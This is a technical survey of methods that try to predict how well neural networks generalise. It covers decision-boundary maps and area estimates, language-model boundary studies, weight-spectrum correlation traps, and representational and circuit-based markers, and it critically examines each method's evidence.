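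All the PGDL networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by generalisation gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. A developer with a clean held-out set could measure that accuracy directly and rank the networks more reliably, so the boundary measures are useful mainly when there is no such set. Even then, artificial test images are a strong alternative. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel cite a study in which accuracy on images generated by a separate model predicted generalisation very well.

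### Computing a slice exactly

A grid of 2,500 points can miss a region narrower than the gaps between them. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by calculating the boundary on a slice exactly, up to rounding errors. The method works for networks whose units are piecewise linear. The most common kind, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero output, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, and any boundary between two classes is straight.

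A network with two inputs, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose its score is max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1, and its answer changes where the score is zero. The lines x = 0 and y = 0 divide the plane into four pieces:

| Piece | Score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x and y both positive | x + y − 1 | The line x + y = 1 |
| Only x positive | x − 1 | The line x = 1 |
| Only y positive | y − 1 | The line y = 1 |
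| Neither positive | −1 | None |

The full boundary consists of three straight segments joined end to end. SplineCam does the same for a deep network, one layer at a time. Each unit in the first layer adds a line across the slice, and these lines cut it into pieces. Within each piece, the units in the second layer add straight lines that divide it further. After the last hidden layer, the method solves within each piece for the line where the classes have equal scores.

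The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. For a network with one layer of 1,000 units and 8 million parameters, SplineCam found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces. Humayun and colleagues had to simplify the VGG networks by replacing their max-pooling layers, so the slices are exact for the altered networks.

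People can also inspect the images in an exact slice that lie precisely on the boundary. In a network trained on handwritten digits, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place. Inspection can reveal a specific fault like this, which an average score would not show.

It is less clear whether the number of linear pieces predicts generalisation. A single class region, where the network gives the same answer throughout, can contain thousands of neighbouring pieces. Convolutional networks had far more pieces than fully connected ones with a similar number of parameters, for example 8,814 against 318 on handwritten digits. In VGG11, training on altered copies of the images greatly increased the number of pieces around test images, which Humayun and colleagues take as a sign of better generalisation. By contrast, greater fragmentation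 into class regions suggests worse generalisation. Humayun and colleagues did not test whether their counts could rank a large set of networks by accuracy.

### Estimating the area of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the size of the boundary without drawing it. The size of a surface with n − 1 dimensions is the equivalent of area, although they call it volume. Imagine a thin layer that extends a distance ε on each side of the boundary. Its volume is approximately 2ε times the area of the boundary, as long as ε is small compared with the bends. The share p of random points that fall inside the layer therefore gives an estimate:

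area per unit volume ≈ p / 2ε

If 3% of points lie within 0.01 of the boundary, its area is about 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 per unit volume. A flat boundary straight across the middle of a cube with sides of length 1 has an area of 1, and 2% of the cube lies within 0.01 of it. An area of 1.5 means the boundary tilts, bends or crosses the cube more than once.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of points but not on the number of dimensions, so the method can work where a grid fails. With 100,000 points, the margin of error for a share of 3% is about 0.1 percentage points, so the area lies between about 1.45 and 1.55.

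In practice, Burfitt and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Choose where to measure. One option is a small cube around each training image. Another is a small cube around each of many boundary points, which they find by repeatedly halving lines between images of different classes.
2. Draw 100,000 random points from these cubes.
3. For each point, use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, and change every pixel by up to ε. If the answer changes, count the point as near the boundary.

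The gradient test is fast but can miss a nearby boundary, which makes the estimated area too small. It also measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, whereas the formula uses straight-line distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the two differ by a nearly constant factor in high dimensions, so areas are still comparable between networks. This holds if the boundary faces in a random direction. But for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the factor can range from 1, if only one pixel affects the answer, to about 55, if all pixels matter equally. The comparison could therefore mislead if one network relies on far fewer pixels than another.

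The experiments used three sets of small images and networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units. In convolutional networks, the decision boundary's area near the training images was smallest at about the amount of dropout that gave the best test accuracy, or slightly below it. The boundary's area between the classes generally increased with dropout, so a smaller area was a good sign only near the training images.

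Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On images of clothing, the area near the training images fell steadily as dropout increased, while test accuracy peaked where the area between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy curve had three small peaks, matching three low points in the area between classes. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy tends to occur at a turning point in one of the two areas. But both curves are noisy and either a high or a low point counts as a match, so some matches are likely to occur by chance. A developer without test data would not know which turning point to use.

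### Do well-trained networks have simple boundaries?

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, found that well-trained networks have almost linear boundaries, which seems hard to reconcile with the fragmented planes. Yao trained VGG19, another image network, on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. In plots of the boundary between cats and dogs, complicated shapes appeared late in training, when the network was right on more than 99% of the training images, but by the end the boundary was a nearly straight line.

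The two results concern different spaces. Somepalli and colleagues examined the input space, where each point is an image. Yao examined the embedding space, where each point is the list of 512 numbers that VGG19 calculates from an image just before its final layer. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the final layer gives class i the score wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. Cats and dogs then have equal scores where

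(w_cat − w_dog) · φ(x) + b_cat − b_dog = 0

This is the equation of a flat surface in the embedding space, whether the network is trained or not. In the input space, the same boundary can have any shape that φ can produce. For example, if the embedding of a point (x, y) is the single number x² + y² and the answer changes when this number reaches 1, the boundary is one point in the embedding space but a circle in the input space.

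Since the surface is flat, the complicated shapes in Yao's earlier plots may have come from the way the plots were made. To draw a boundary in two dimensions, Yao assigned each point of the plot the average embedding of the nearest training images. Where cats and dogs overlap in the plot, these averages can switch back and forth between the two classes, which makes the boundary look ragged. The plots are therefore better evidence of how well the network has separated its training images than of the boundary's shape.

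Mouton, Rabe and colleagues also measured fragmentation on planes through the hidden layers and found that it decreased from each layer to the next. A boundary that is highly fragmented in the input space can thus become simple near the output, which helps to connect the two findings.

Yao's other finding, which may be more useful in practice, is that the pairs of classes a network separated slowly during training were the ones it confused most on test images. The final network separated cats and dogs cleanly in the training data, but it classified only about 87% of test cats correctly, compared with about 96% for its best class. Earlier checkpoints showed cats and dogs overlapping, a warning that a developer who keeps only the final model would lose. However, the evidence is mainly plots, and Yao did not test it as a numerical predictor.

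### What slices miss

A plane covers only two of an image's 3,072 dimensions, and it usually misses the nearest part of the boundary. If a flat boundary lies at a distance of 1 from an image, a randomly oriented plane through that image typically meets it at a distance of about √(3,072 / 2), or 39. A network can therefore look stable on the plane even though a tiny change in another direction would change its prediction. Planes through three training images are not random, but they need not include that direction either.

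Slices can also make a boundary look more fragmented than it is. Two regions that look separate on a plane may connect outside it, just as two islands may be peaks of the same underwater mountain. Most points on the plane are also blends of images that look like multiple exposures. A blend of three cars may not look like a car, so a network that labels it as something else isn't necessarily making a mistake.

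Taking many slices reduces the risk that one unusual plane determines the result. Humayun and colleagues found that their statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices around the same image, so a few slices may be enough to compare average complexity, though they can't rule out a rare fault.

The tested networks are also small. Those in the area study had about 80,000 to 5 million parameters, and even VGG16, the largest network mentioned here, has less than a tenth as many as a language model with 2 billion. The comparisons with accuracy all used test images similar to the training images, so they don't show whether a simple boundary predicts success on images from a different source. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass could have large margins and smooth regions throughout its training data. These methods are also harder to apply to language models, because pixel values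 can change by tiny amounts but there is no text halfway between two words.

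## What can be learned about the decision boundaries of language models?

A language model's decision boundary is hard to map, partly because there are no intermediate points between two texts. Distance between texts is also hard to define, since adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. The model also writes a sequence of tokens instead of choosing from a short list of classes, and each possible sequence counts as a class. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens that can write up to 32,768 of them, and so has more than 10¹⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. Most researchers have avoided these problems by using tasks with numerical inputs and only two possible answers.

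### Labelled points in a prompt

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) was the first direct study. It used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each example was a pair of numbers with a label, such as "64 24" with the label "Bar". A prompt contained between 8 and 256 examples, followed by one unlabelled pair. The model's answer was the label with the higher probability as the next token. Repeating this for every pair on a 50 by 50 grid produced a map of the model's answers.

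The seven models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, a Llama model pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A straight line separated the two classes in some tasks, while in others the classes formed concentric circles or interlocking crescents. The maps were fragmented, with many separate regions for the same label, even when a straight line could separate the classes. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their maps were no smoother, and even GPT-4o's was fragmented. Adding examples also raised accuracy without smoothing the map.

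A model can have both high accuracy and a fragmented map, partly because the two are based on different points. The test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid covered the whole rectangle around them, including areas with no examples. A stray region there doesn't affect the test score. Zhao and colleagues also judged smoothness by looking at the maps rather than counting regions, so they could have missed small differences between models.

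The maps also changed when the researchers reordered the examples, swapped the label names or stored the parameters with 4 bits instead of 8. Changing the precision mainly affected points where the model gave each label a probability of about 50%, so some of the fragmentation comes from small differences between the two labels' probabilities.

Fine-tuning a model on the examples in the prompt did not smooth its map, but fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 other artificial classification tasks did when it changed the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt, or the layer that first converts tokens into numbers. Changing only the final layer helped much less. A model fine-tuned only on tasks with straight-line boundaries also produced smoother maps for tasks with curved boundaries and for tasks with three or four classes. So the architecture can represent smooth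 boundaries, but ordinary pretraining had not produced them. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model adapted to tables still had less smooth boundaries than other kinds of model, so fine-tuning for tables may not always be enough.

Zhao and colleagues also added labels for the points where the model was least certain. This made the map smoother and raised accuracy more than labelling the same number of random points did.

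### Results for newer models

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) made similar maps for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, using 20 tasks with 60 labelled points each and a 20 by 20 grid. The maps closely resembled those of standard classifiers. A Gaussian process gave the same answer as Claude on 91.6% of grid points, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example on 91.0%. Most disagreements with the Gaussian process were near the boundaries. The open model Qwen3-235B also behaved most like classifiers based on distance.

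This may be an improvement over the models of 2024, but each newer map is a majority vote over ten runs with the grid points in different orders, and voting hides instability. If a single run labels a point correctly 80% of the time, the majority of ten independent runs will be right about 98% of the time.

The resemblance to standard classifiers also disappeared in tables with more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random mixtures of the original columns to change the width of a table while keeping much of its information. Opus 4.6 was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the table got wider. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label. It could still find and copy one particular column out of 60, so it had no trouble reading the table. However, the model had no tools, and with code it could have fitted a standard classifier.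 Garnelo and Czarnecki developed a competing model for tables, so they have an interest in the result.

### The decision potential surface

Liang and colleagues define a boundary for models that write whole texts. Their decision potential function is

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²

where y₁ and y₂ are the most probable and second most probable outputs for the prompt x. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, Φ is (ln 2)², or about 0.48. If both are 0.4, Φ is 0. The decision boundary consists of all prompts for which Φ is 0. The values of Φ over a collection of prompts form the decision potential surface, which is low where the model has a close call and high where it has a clear favourite.

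Nobody can compare every possible output, so Liang and colleagues draw K outputs from the model at random and use the two most probable ones among them. Their main theorem limits the error of this estimate to

2R² √(ln(4/δ) / 2K)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities in the sample. The chance of a larger error is supposed to be at most δ, plus a small allowance for samples that miss the most probable output.

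This limit can't hold in general, because a sample can easily miss the second most probable output. Suppose one output has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.001, and 499,000 others have one in a million each. A sample of 100 outputs will miss the second most probable one about 90% of the time. The estimate of Φ is then about 172 instead of 39, an error of about 134. With δ = 5%, the formula gives a limit of only 51.

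A second theorem avoids this problem by requiring a sample large enough to contain both leading outputs. If the less probable of the two has probability p, ln(2/δ)/p samples are enough to give the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, that is about 3,700 samples for 95% confidence. For a long text, even the most probable version might have a probability of one in a billion, so the method would need billions of samples.

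Liang and colleagues tested the estimates mainly on Llama 3.2 1B, treating the estimate from 20,000 samples per prompt as the true value. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 about 90% of the time. When Φ is 64, one output is about 3,000 times as probable as the other, so an error of this size can make two outputs look equally probable when one is much more probable.

They also drew the surface for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On harmful requests, it was lower and flatter after safety training, which they interpret as a broad preference for refusing. But the surface is low whenever the two most likely outputs have nearly equal probability, whether these are two wordings of the same refusal or a refusal and a harmful answer. Training Llama 2 7B to forget a Harry Potter book could make the surface jagged for unrelated prompts, though training on other text at the same time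 reduced this damage. Neither experiment tests whether the surface predicts accuracy on new data.

### Asking a model to find its own boundary

Another approach is to ask a model how an input would have to change for its own answer to change, and then to try the edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this measurable by using inputs with only a few features:

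1. They asked the model about every combination of features. For example, there were 1,920 combinations of age and education for the question of whether a person earns more than $50,000. The answers gave a complete map of the boundary.
2. For each combination, they asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest revision that would do this.
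3. They looked up the revised input on the map to see whether the answer changed, and compared the revision with the smallest one that would have worked.

The size of an edit is the average change across the features, with each change divided by its feature's range. Raising a person's age by 8 years on a scale from 17 to 96, with no change in education, gives (8/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.05. The overshoot of a successful edit is its size minus the size of the smallest successful edit. The table shows averages for seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

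| Task | Any edit: worked | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: worked | Smallest edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make any edit, they usually made a needlessly large one. To push a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest allowed size in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little, and even o3's edits worked only 32% to 50% of the time, depending on the task.

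An unstable boundary doesn't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and its answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. Difficulty measuring distance doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four inputs 98% of the time or more. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict how it would answer the revised question. Telling it to make this prediction raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

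Edits to ordinary text can work more often. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters to make minimal changes to film reviews and sentence pairs. Success rates ranged from 3% to 96% and rose by about 12 points with each doubling of model size. But a model can easily reverse a reviewer's opinion by changing every word of praise or blame, which may go far past the decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained but could not search all possible texts for the smallest successful edit.

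Training can improve a model's predictions of whether a given edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), this improvement carried over to prompts from a different source. A second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the training does not seem to give a model special access to its own decision boundary.

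### From toy tasks to ordinary prompts

The maps made from pairs of numbers are weak evidence about how language models classify text. Zhao and colleagues also tried six text tasks, including news topics and hate speech, and again found irregular regions. But they first reduced each text to two coordinates and gave Llama 3 8B only those, so these maps don't show how the model classifies the texts themselves.

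Ordinary prompts also let a model use what it already knows. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with simple classifiers that used the same labelled texts. On news topics, GPT-4o mini scored 89% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 88% with ten examples. On film reviews, GPT-4o mini scored 92% and the classifier 72%, probably because the language model already knew which words express approval. A model has no such knowledge to use when numbers are labelled "Foo" and "Bar", so its boundary may be more irregular in toy tasks than in familiar ones. The narrow band of unstable answers on the income question fits this explanation.

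A boundary can also be extremely ragged at a scale too small to matter for most prompts. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the lists of numbers that represent the prompt "The capital of France is" inside Llama 3.1 8B until two next tokens were almost equally probable. They then varied these numbers by at most 0.00000001 in each of two directions. On each of three such planes, rounding errors split the model's answers into roughly 800 regions. When they started from ordinary prompts without creating a near-tie, most tiny steps left the model's final internal state exactly the same. The altered numbers also don't correspond to any text a user could type.

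A ragged decision boundary matters more when more real inputs lie near it. If only 2% of prompts fall where the answer is unstable, the instability can change accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Researchers can't measure the share of real prompts near the boundary using grid points they chose themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues provide more relevant examples, because they started mainly from real conversations between users and chatbots. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with inputs called "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Other slight changes in wording had harmless effects, such as changing the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna. The researchers selected cases where a model had behaved unexpectedly, so their examples show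 that small edits can matter in ordinary use, but not how often they do.

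## Do weights and internal representations warn of poor generalisation?

A map of a decision boundary depends on which inputs researchers choose to test. A network's weights stay the same whatever the input, and anyone who downloads an open model can examine them, even without its training data or a clean test set. Other researchers study internal representations, the lists of numbers a network calculates between input and output. They hope to find markers, which are numbers calculated from a model's internals and familiar data that warn of failure on unfamiliar data.

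### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix of weights, W. If W has N rows and M columns, with N ≥ M, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly W stretches each of M perpendicular directions. These eigenvalues together form the layer's spectrum.

If the weights were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix would lie between

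σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a 1967 result that also gives the shape of the spectrum. For a layer with 784 inputs, 200 outputs and σ = 1, the range is 0.24 to 2.27. An eigenvalue of 5 would be strong evidence that the weights are not random in this sense.

Trained layers usually have many eigenvalues above the range. According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the density of large eigenvalues λ falls roughly as λ^(−α). With α = 2, the density is 100 times lower at λ = 100 than at λ = 10, and with α = 4 it is 10,000 times lower. The theory predicts that layers generalise best when α is about 2. Values of α above 5 or 6 suggest that a layer has learned little, and values below 2 suggest overfitting.

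Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, tested this on their network for handwritten digits, which first grokked and much later lost much of its test accuracy (anti-grokking). The average α was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at the highest test accuracy and 1.1 after the decline. α therefore distinguished the network before grokking from the network after the decline, although both had high training accuracy and low test accuracy. Several other measures, including the sparsity of the network's internal activity, did not reveal the late decline. But a developer who trained until α reached 2 would have stopped too late, because test accuracy peaked at an α of 2.9.

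### Correlation traps

Prakash and Martin's later work relies more on a different sign, the correlation trap, which *SETOL* (2025) introduced. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix keeps their values but destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the spectrum of the shuffled matrix should fit the Marchenko–Pastur law. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix that lies further above the range predicted by this law than the small random variations in any finite matrix would explain.

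Shuffling removes every pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so a trap can only come from their values. The most obvious cause is a few very large weights. A single weight of size a produces an eigenvalue of at least a²/N, so in the layer with 784 inputs, one weight about 42 times the typical size would be enough to cause a trap.

In May 2026 Prakash and Martin counted traps in all three networks where they had observed anti-grokking: the digit network, the modular-addition transformer and the GPT-2-style model. The table gives averages for the first two networks, taken over several checkpoints in each phase.

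| Network | Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traps per weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Before grokking | 73% | 49% | 0 |
| Digits | Good generalisation | 100% | 89% | 0 |
| Digits | After the decline | 100% | 62% | 4.6 |
| Modular addition | Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Modular addition | Good generalisation | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Modular addition | After the decline | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

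In the GPT-2-style model, traps appeared about when its test loss began to rise. In the digit network, weight decay made the decline milder and reduced the number of traps. The network's first layer ended with an average of 7.5 traps without weight decay and 2 with it.

However, one or two traps are not a reliable sign of poor generalisation. In another set of measurements, the digit network averaged 2.3 traps in total while it generalised well and 34 after the decline.

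The overall size of the weights, a simpler measure, may give much the same warning. In the digit network it averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during good generalisation and 27.6 after the decline. Prakash and Martin reply that nobody knows what overall size should count as too large, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law provides a threshold for traps. They also argue that traps are more than a few large weights, because 23 traps remained after they set about 38 of the largest weights to zero, matching the original number of traps. But those weights were a tiny fraction of the network's roughly 199,000, and zeroing them still removed 40% of the traps. Better evidence that counting traps adds information comes from kurtosis, a standard measure of how extreme the largest values are, which followed the decline in the language model but not in the modular-addition network.

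### Which traps do harm?

Some traps have no effect on a network's answers, and some even support correct ones. Prakash and Martin therefore estimate the influence of each trap:

1. They shuffle a weight matrix, keep a record of the shuffle and find a trap.
2. They remove the trap from the shuffled matrix and reverse the shuffle, which gives an edited version of the original layer.
3. They feed random inputs to the original and edited networks and measure how much the output probabilities differ.

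The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Its rank correlation with the change in test error after removing each trap was 0.85 for the digit network, 0.90 for modular addition and 0.71 for the GPT-2-style model. Random inputs can therefore identify the traps whose removal changes test error most, but not whether removing them raises or lowers it. That requires labelled examples, which a developer could use to measure test accuracy directly.

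A simplified linear model helps explain why an outlier can be harmful or helpful. The model has c times as many input dimensions as training examples, and one direction in the data, which is relevant to the answer, varies more than the others by an amount γ. This direction produces a visible outlier in the spectrum when γ exceeds √c, but increases the error only when γ is less than c(c − 2). With c = 10, an outlier is harmful if γ is between about 3.2 and 80, and helpful above that. The model describes outliers in the data, not in shuffled weights, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

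Removing traps can also partly repair a network. The digit network's test accuracy had fallen to 50.3%. After 3,000 more passes over the data, it reached 64.5% if the researchers removed traps along the way, 58.9% if they instead made equally large changes to the network's largest weights, and 50.8% if they did neither. The traps were therefore at least partly responsible for the errors, although the repaired network's accuracy was still far below the 89% that such networks had averaged at their best.

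### Tests on larger models and by other researchers

Martin's company develops WeightWatcher, the free software that detects the traps, so independent tests are important. Prakash and Martin also ran the software on OpenAI's open language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found traps in many layers. They did not test whether these traps affect the models' answers, and they warn against using trap counts as a general score for quality or overfitting. At most, the counts can help researchers choose which layers to examine.

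Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested other WeightWatcher measures, but not traps. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and 44 on a table of numerical data. One measure, the log α-norm, combines α with the size of the eigenvalues. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was −0.39 for the photographs and −0.08 for the table, so it was a poor guide to overfitting.

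Another measure, the stable rank, is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. In heavy-tailed theory, a high stable rank is a sign of weights that are still close to random and generalise badly. In these experiments, however, networks with a higher stable rank had higher test accuracy, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57. Preen and Smith suspect the stable rank mainly reflected network size.

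The stable rank was more useful for estimating privacy risk. Preen and Smith tried to work out from each network's output which records it had trained on. Their success correlated more strongly with the stable rank (0.87 for photographs and 0.60 for the table) than with the generalisation gap (0.68 and 0.54). A spectrum may therefore reveal memorisation of individual records even when it is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. But if the stable rank mostly measures network size, the result may only mean that larger networks memorise more.

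### The shape of a class inside the network

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked at the embeddings that an image classifier calculates just before its final layer. The embeddings of all the images in one class form a cloud of points. They call this cloud, including the space between its points, an object manifold. The classifier can tell two classes apart if a flat surface separates their manifolds.

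To measure how easily the classes separate, imagine keeping only n randomly chosen directions of the embedding space. As n gets smaller, the manifolds are more likely to overlap. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest n at which a flat surface still separates them at least half the time. It is given by

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes. The effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which each class varies, counting only variation that matters for separating the classes. The effective radius, R, is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from zero. The effective utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes without making them much easier to separate. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is about 11. If D falls to 8, N_crit falls to about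 9, so the classes are easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, optimisers, learning rates, strengths of weight decay and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data and between 88% and 95% on the test data. The researchers then froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100. On their conference poster, Chou and colleagues report how strongly two measures on CIFAR-10 correlated with the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-100:

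| Architecture | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The effective dimension was the better predictor for every architecture. It also worked when the researchers calculated it from training images alone. High utility was also a sign of good generalisation in most comparisons.

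A low effective dimension predicts worse results even though it makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues attribute this to overspecialisation. A network that keeps only the differences between its ten training classes may discard details it would need for other classes. The rule applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy, since an untrained network also has a high effective dimension.

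This experiment measures whether a network's features are useful for a new task, not whether its existing answers stay correct on unfamiliar images. When Chou and colleagues added noise, fog and other corruptions to images from the original ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images. They suggest that a low effective dimension may be a sign of shortcuts, but they did not test this on data with a known shortcut, such as birds on the wrong background.

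### Choosing between released models

Chou and colleagues next tried their markers on 20 architectures from the software library PyTorch, each available with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, so most developers would choose them. The researchers predicted that the version with both higher effective dimension and higher utility would do better on new tasks. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error.

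They then trained a new final layer for each of nine other image collections. The markers worked well for RegNet_X 1.6GF, for example. Its v2 weights scored higher than its v1 weights on ImageNet (79.7% against 77.0%), but v1 had the higher effective dimension (11.4 against 9.2) and scored higher on a collection of car photographs (54.0% against 40.5%).

The markers predicted the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across 14 architectures. The poster includes one more architecture, for which five of nine predictions were correct, bringing the total to 97 of 135. Choosing by test accuracy was right only 37% of the time, apparently across all 20 architectures.

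Always choosing v1 does almost as well, and would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The markers favoured v2 for only one of the 14 architectures, WideResNet, where v2 won on eight of the nine collections. Their whole advantage over always choosing v1 comes from that one architecture. The study is therefore convincing evidence that ImageNet accuracy can be a bad guide to performance on new tasks, but only weak evidence that these markers can be used to choose between models.

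The markers also did worst on the two largest vision transformers, with one and four correct predictions out of nine, which is a concern for using them on much bigger models. The advantage of v1 mattered little when the researchers retrained the whole network instead of just the final layer. The two versions then ended at similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

When many measures are tested, some will look successful by chance. Chou and colleagues reduced this risk by first comparing 18 measures on small networks, then testing their chosen pair on the PyTorch models. But other measures and pairs scored between 62% and 76% on the same test, so the chosen pair's success does little to support the theory behind it. The results also may not carry over to language models. Wen and colleagues found that effective rank, a related measure of dimension, could be higher or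 lower in checkpoints that generalised well.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

A marker is more informative if it shows which rule a model has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The string `)(` passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, so how a model classifies it shows which rule the model uses.

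All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like )(, most followed one of the two rules. A few single-layer models trained without weight decay used a cruder rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones. In `())(`, the third symbol breaks the nesting rule because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Some heads consistently gave such symbols more attention than the rest, or consistently less. Models with at least one head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. None of the single-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

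The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 models that turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?", while a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "can the dog that swim will bark?" The training sentences fitted both rules. Models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary verb in familiar sentences tended to follow the correct rule in unfamiliar ones.

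Although these heads predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule, some of them interfered with it. When Li and colleagues forced the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, some models became worse at applying the rule, as expected, but those with the most common kind of head became better. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Experiments on familiar data can therefore give a misleading picture of what a component does on unfamiliar data.

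Li and colleagues knew both possible rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models, but a developer with one large language model has neither advantage. Individual attention heads also probably matter less in larger models. Their paper cites two studies of language models that come closer to practical use. A 2025 study found that internal features that affected a model's answers on familiar data predicted its errors in simulated unfamiliar conditions better than other features did. In a 2026 study, researchers inspected attention patterns in a counting task and used them to design inputs that would make the model fail.

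### Using circuits to choose a model

A more ambitious approach is to find the circuit that produces an answer and use it to judge whether the model will generalise. In an early attempt, *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020) converted digit classifiers into circuits of 35 to 52 million logic gates. If a gate outputs 1 for only a few training images, it may be helping the network recognise those particular images. They replaced such rare outputs with the gate's usual output and measured how far training accuracy fell.

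When the researchers treated an output as rare if it occurred for at most 64 of the 60,000 training images, accuracy fell by about 45% in a network trained on random labels. It fell by 20% in a network trained for 100 epochs on true labels and by 1.4% in one trained for only two. This ranking matches the networks' generalisation gaps but not their accuracy on held-out images, which was 98.2% after 100 epochs of training on true labels and 97% after two. A developer who chose the network with the smallest fall would have picked the less accurate of these two. The result also varied between circuits that computed the same function but were built differently.

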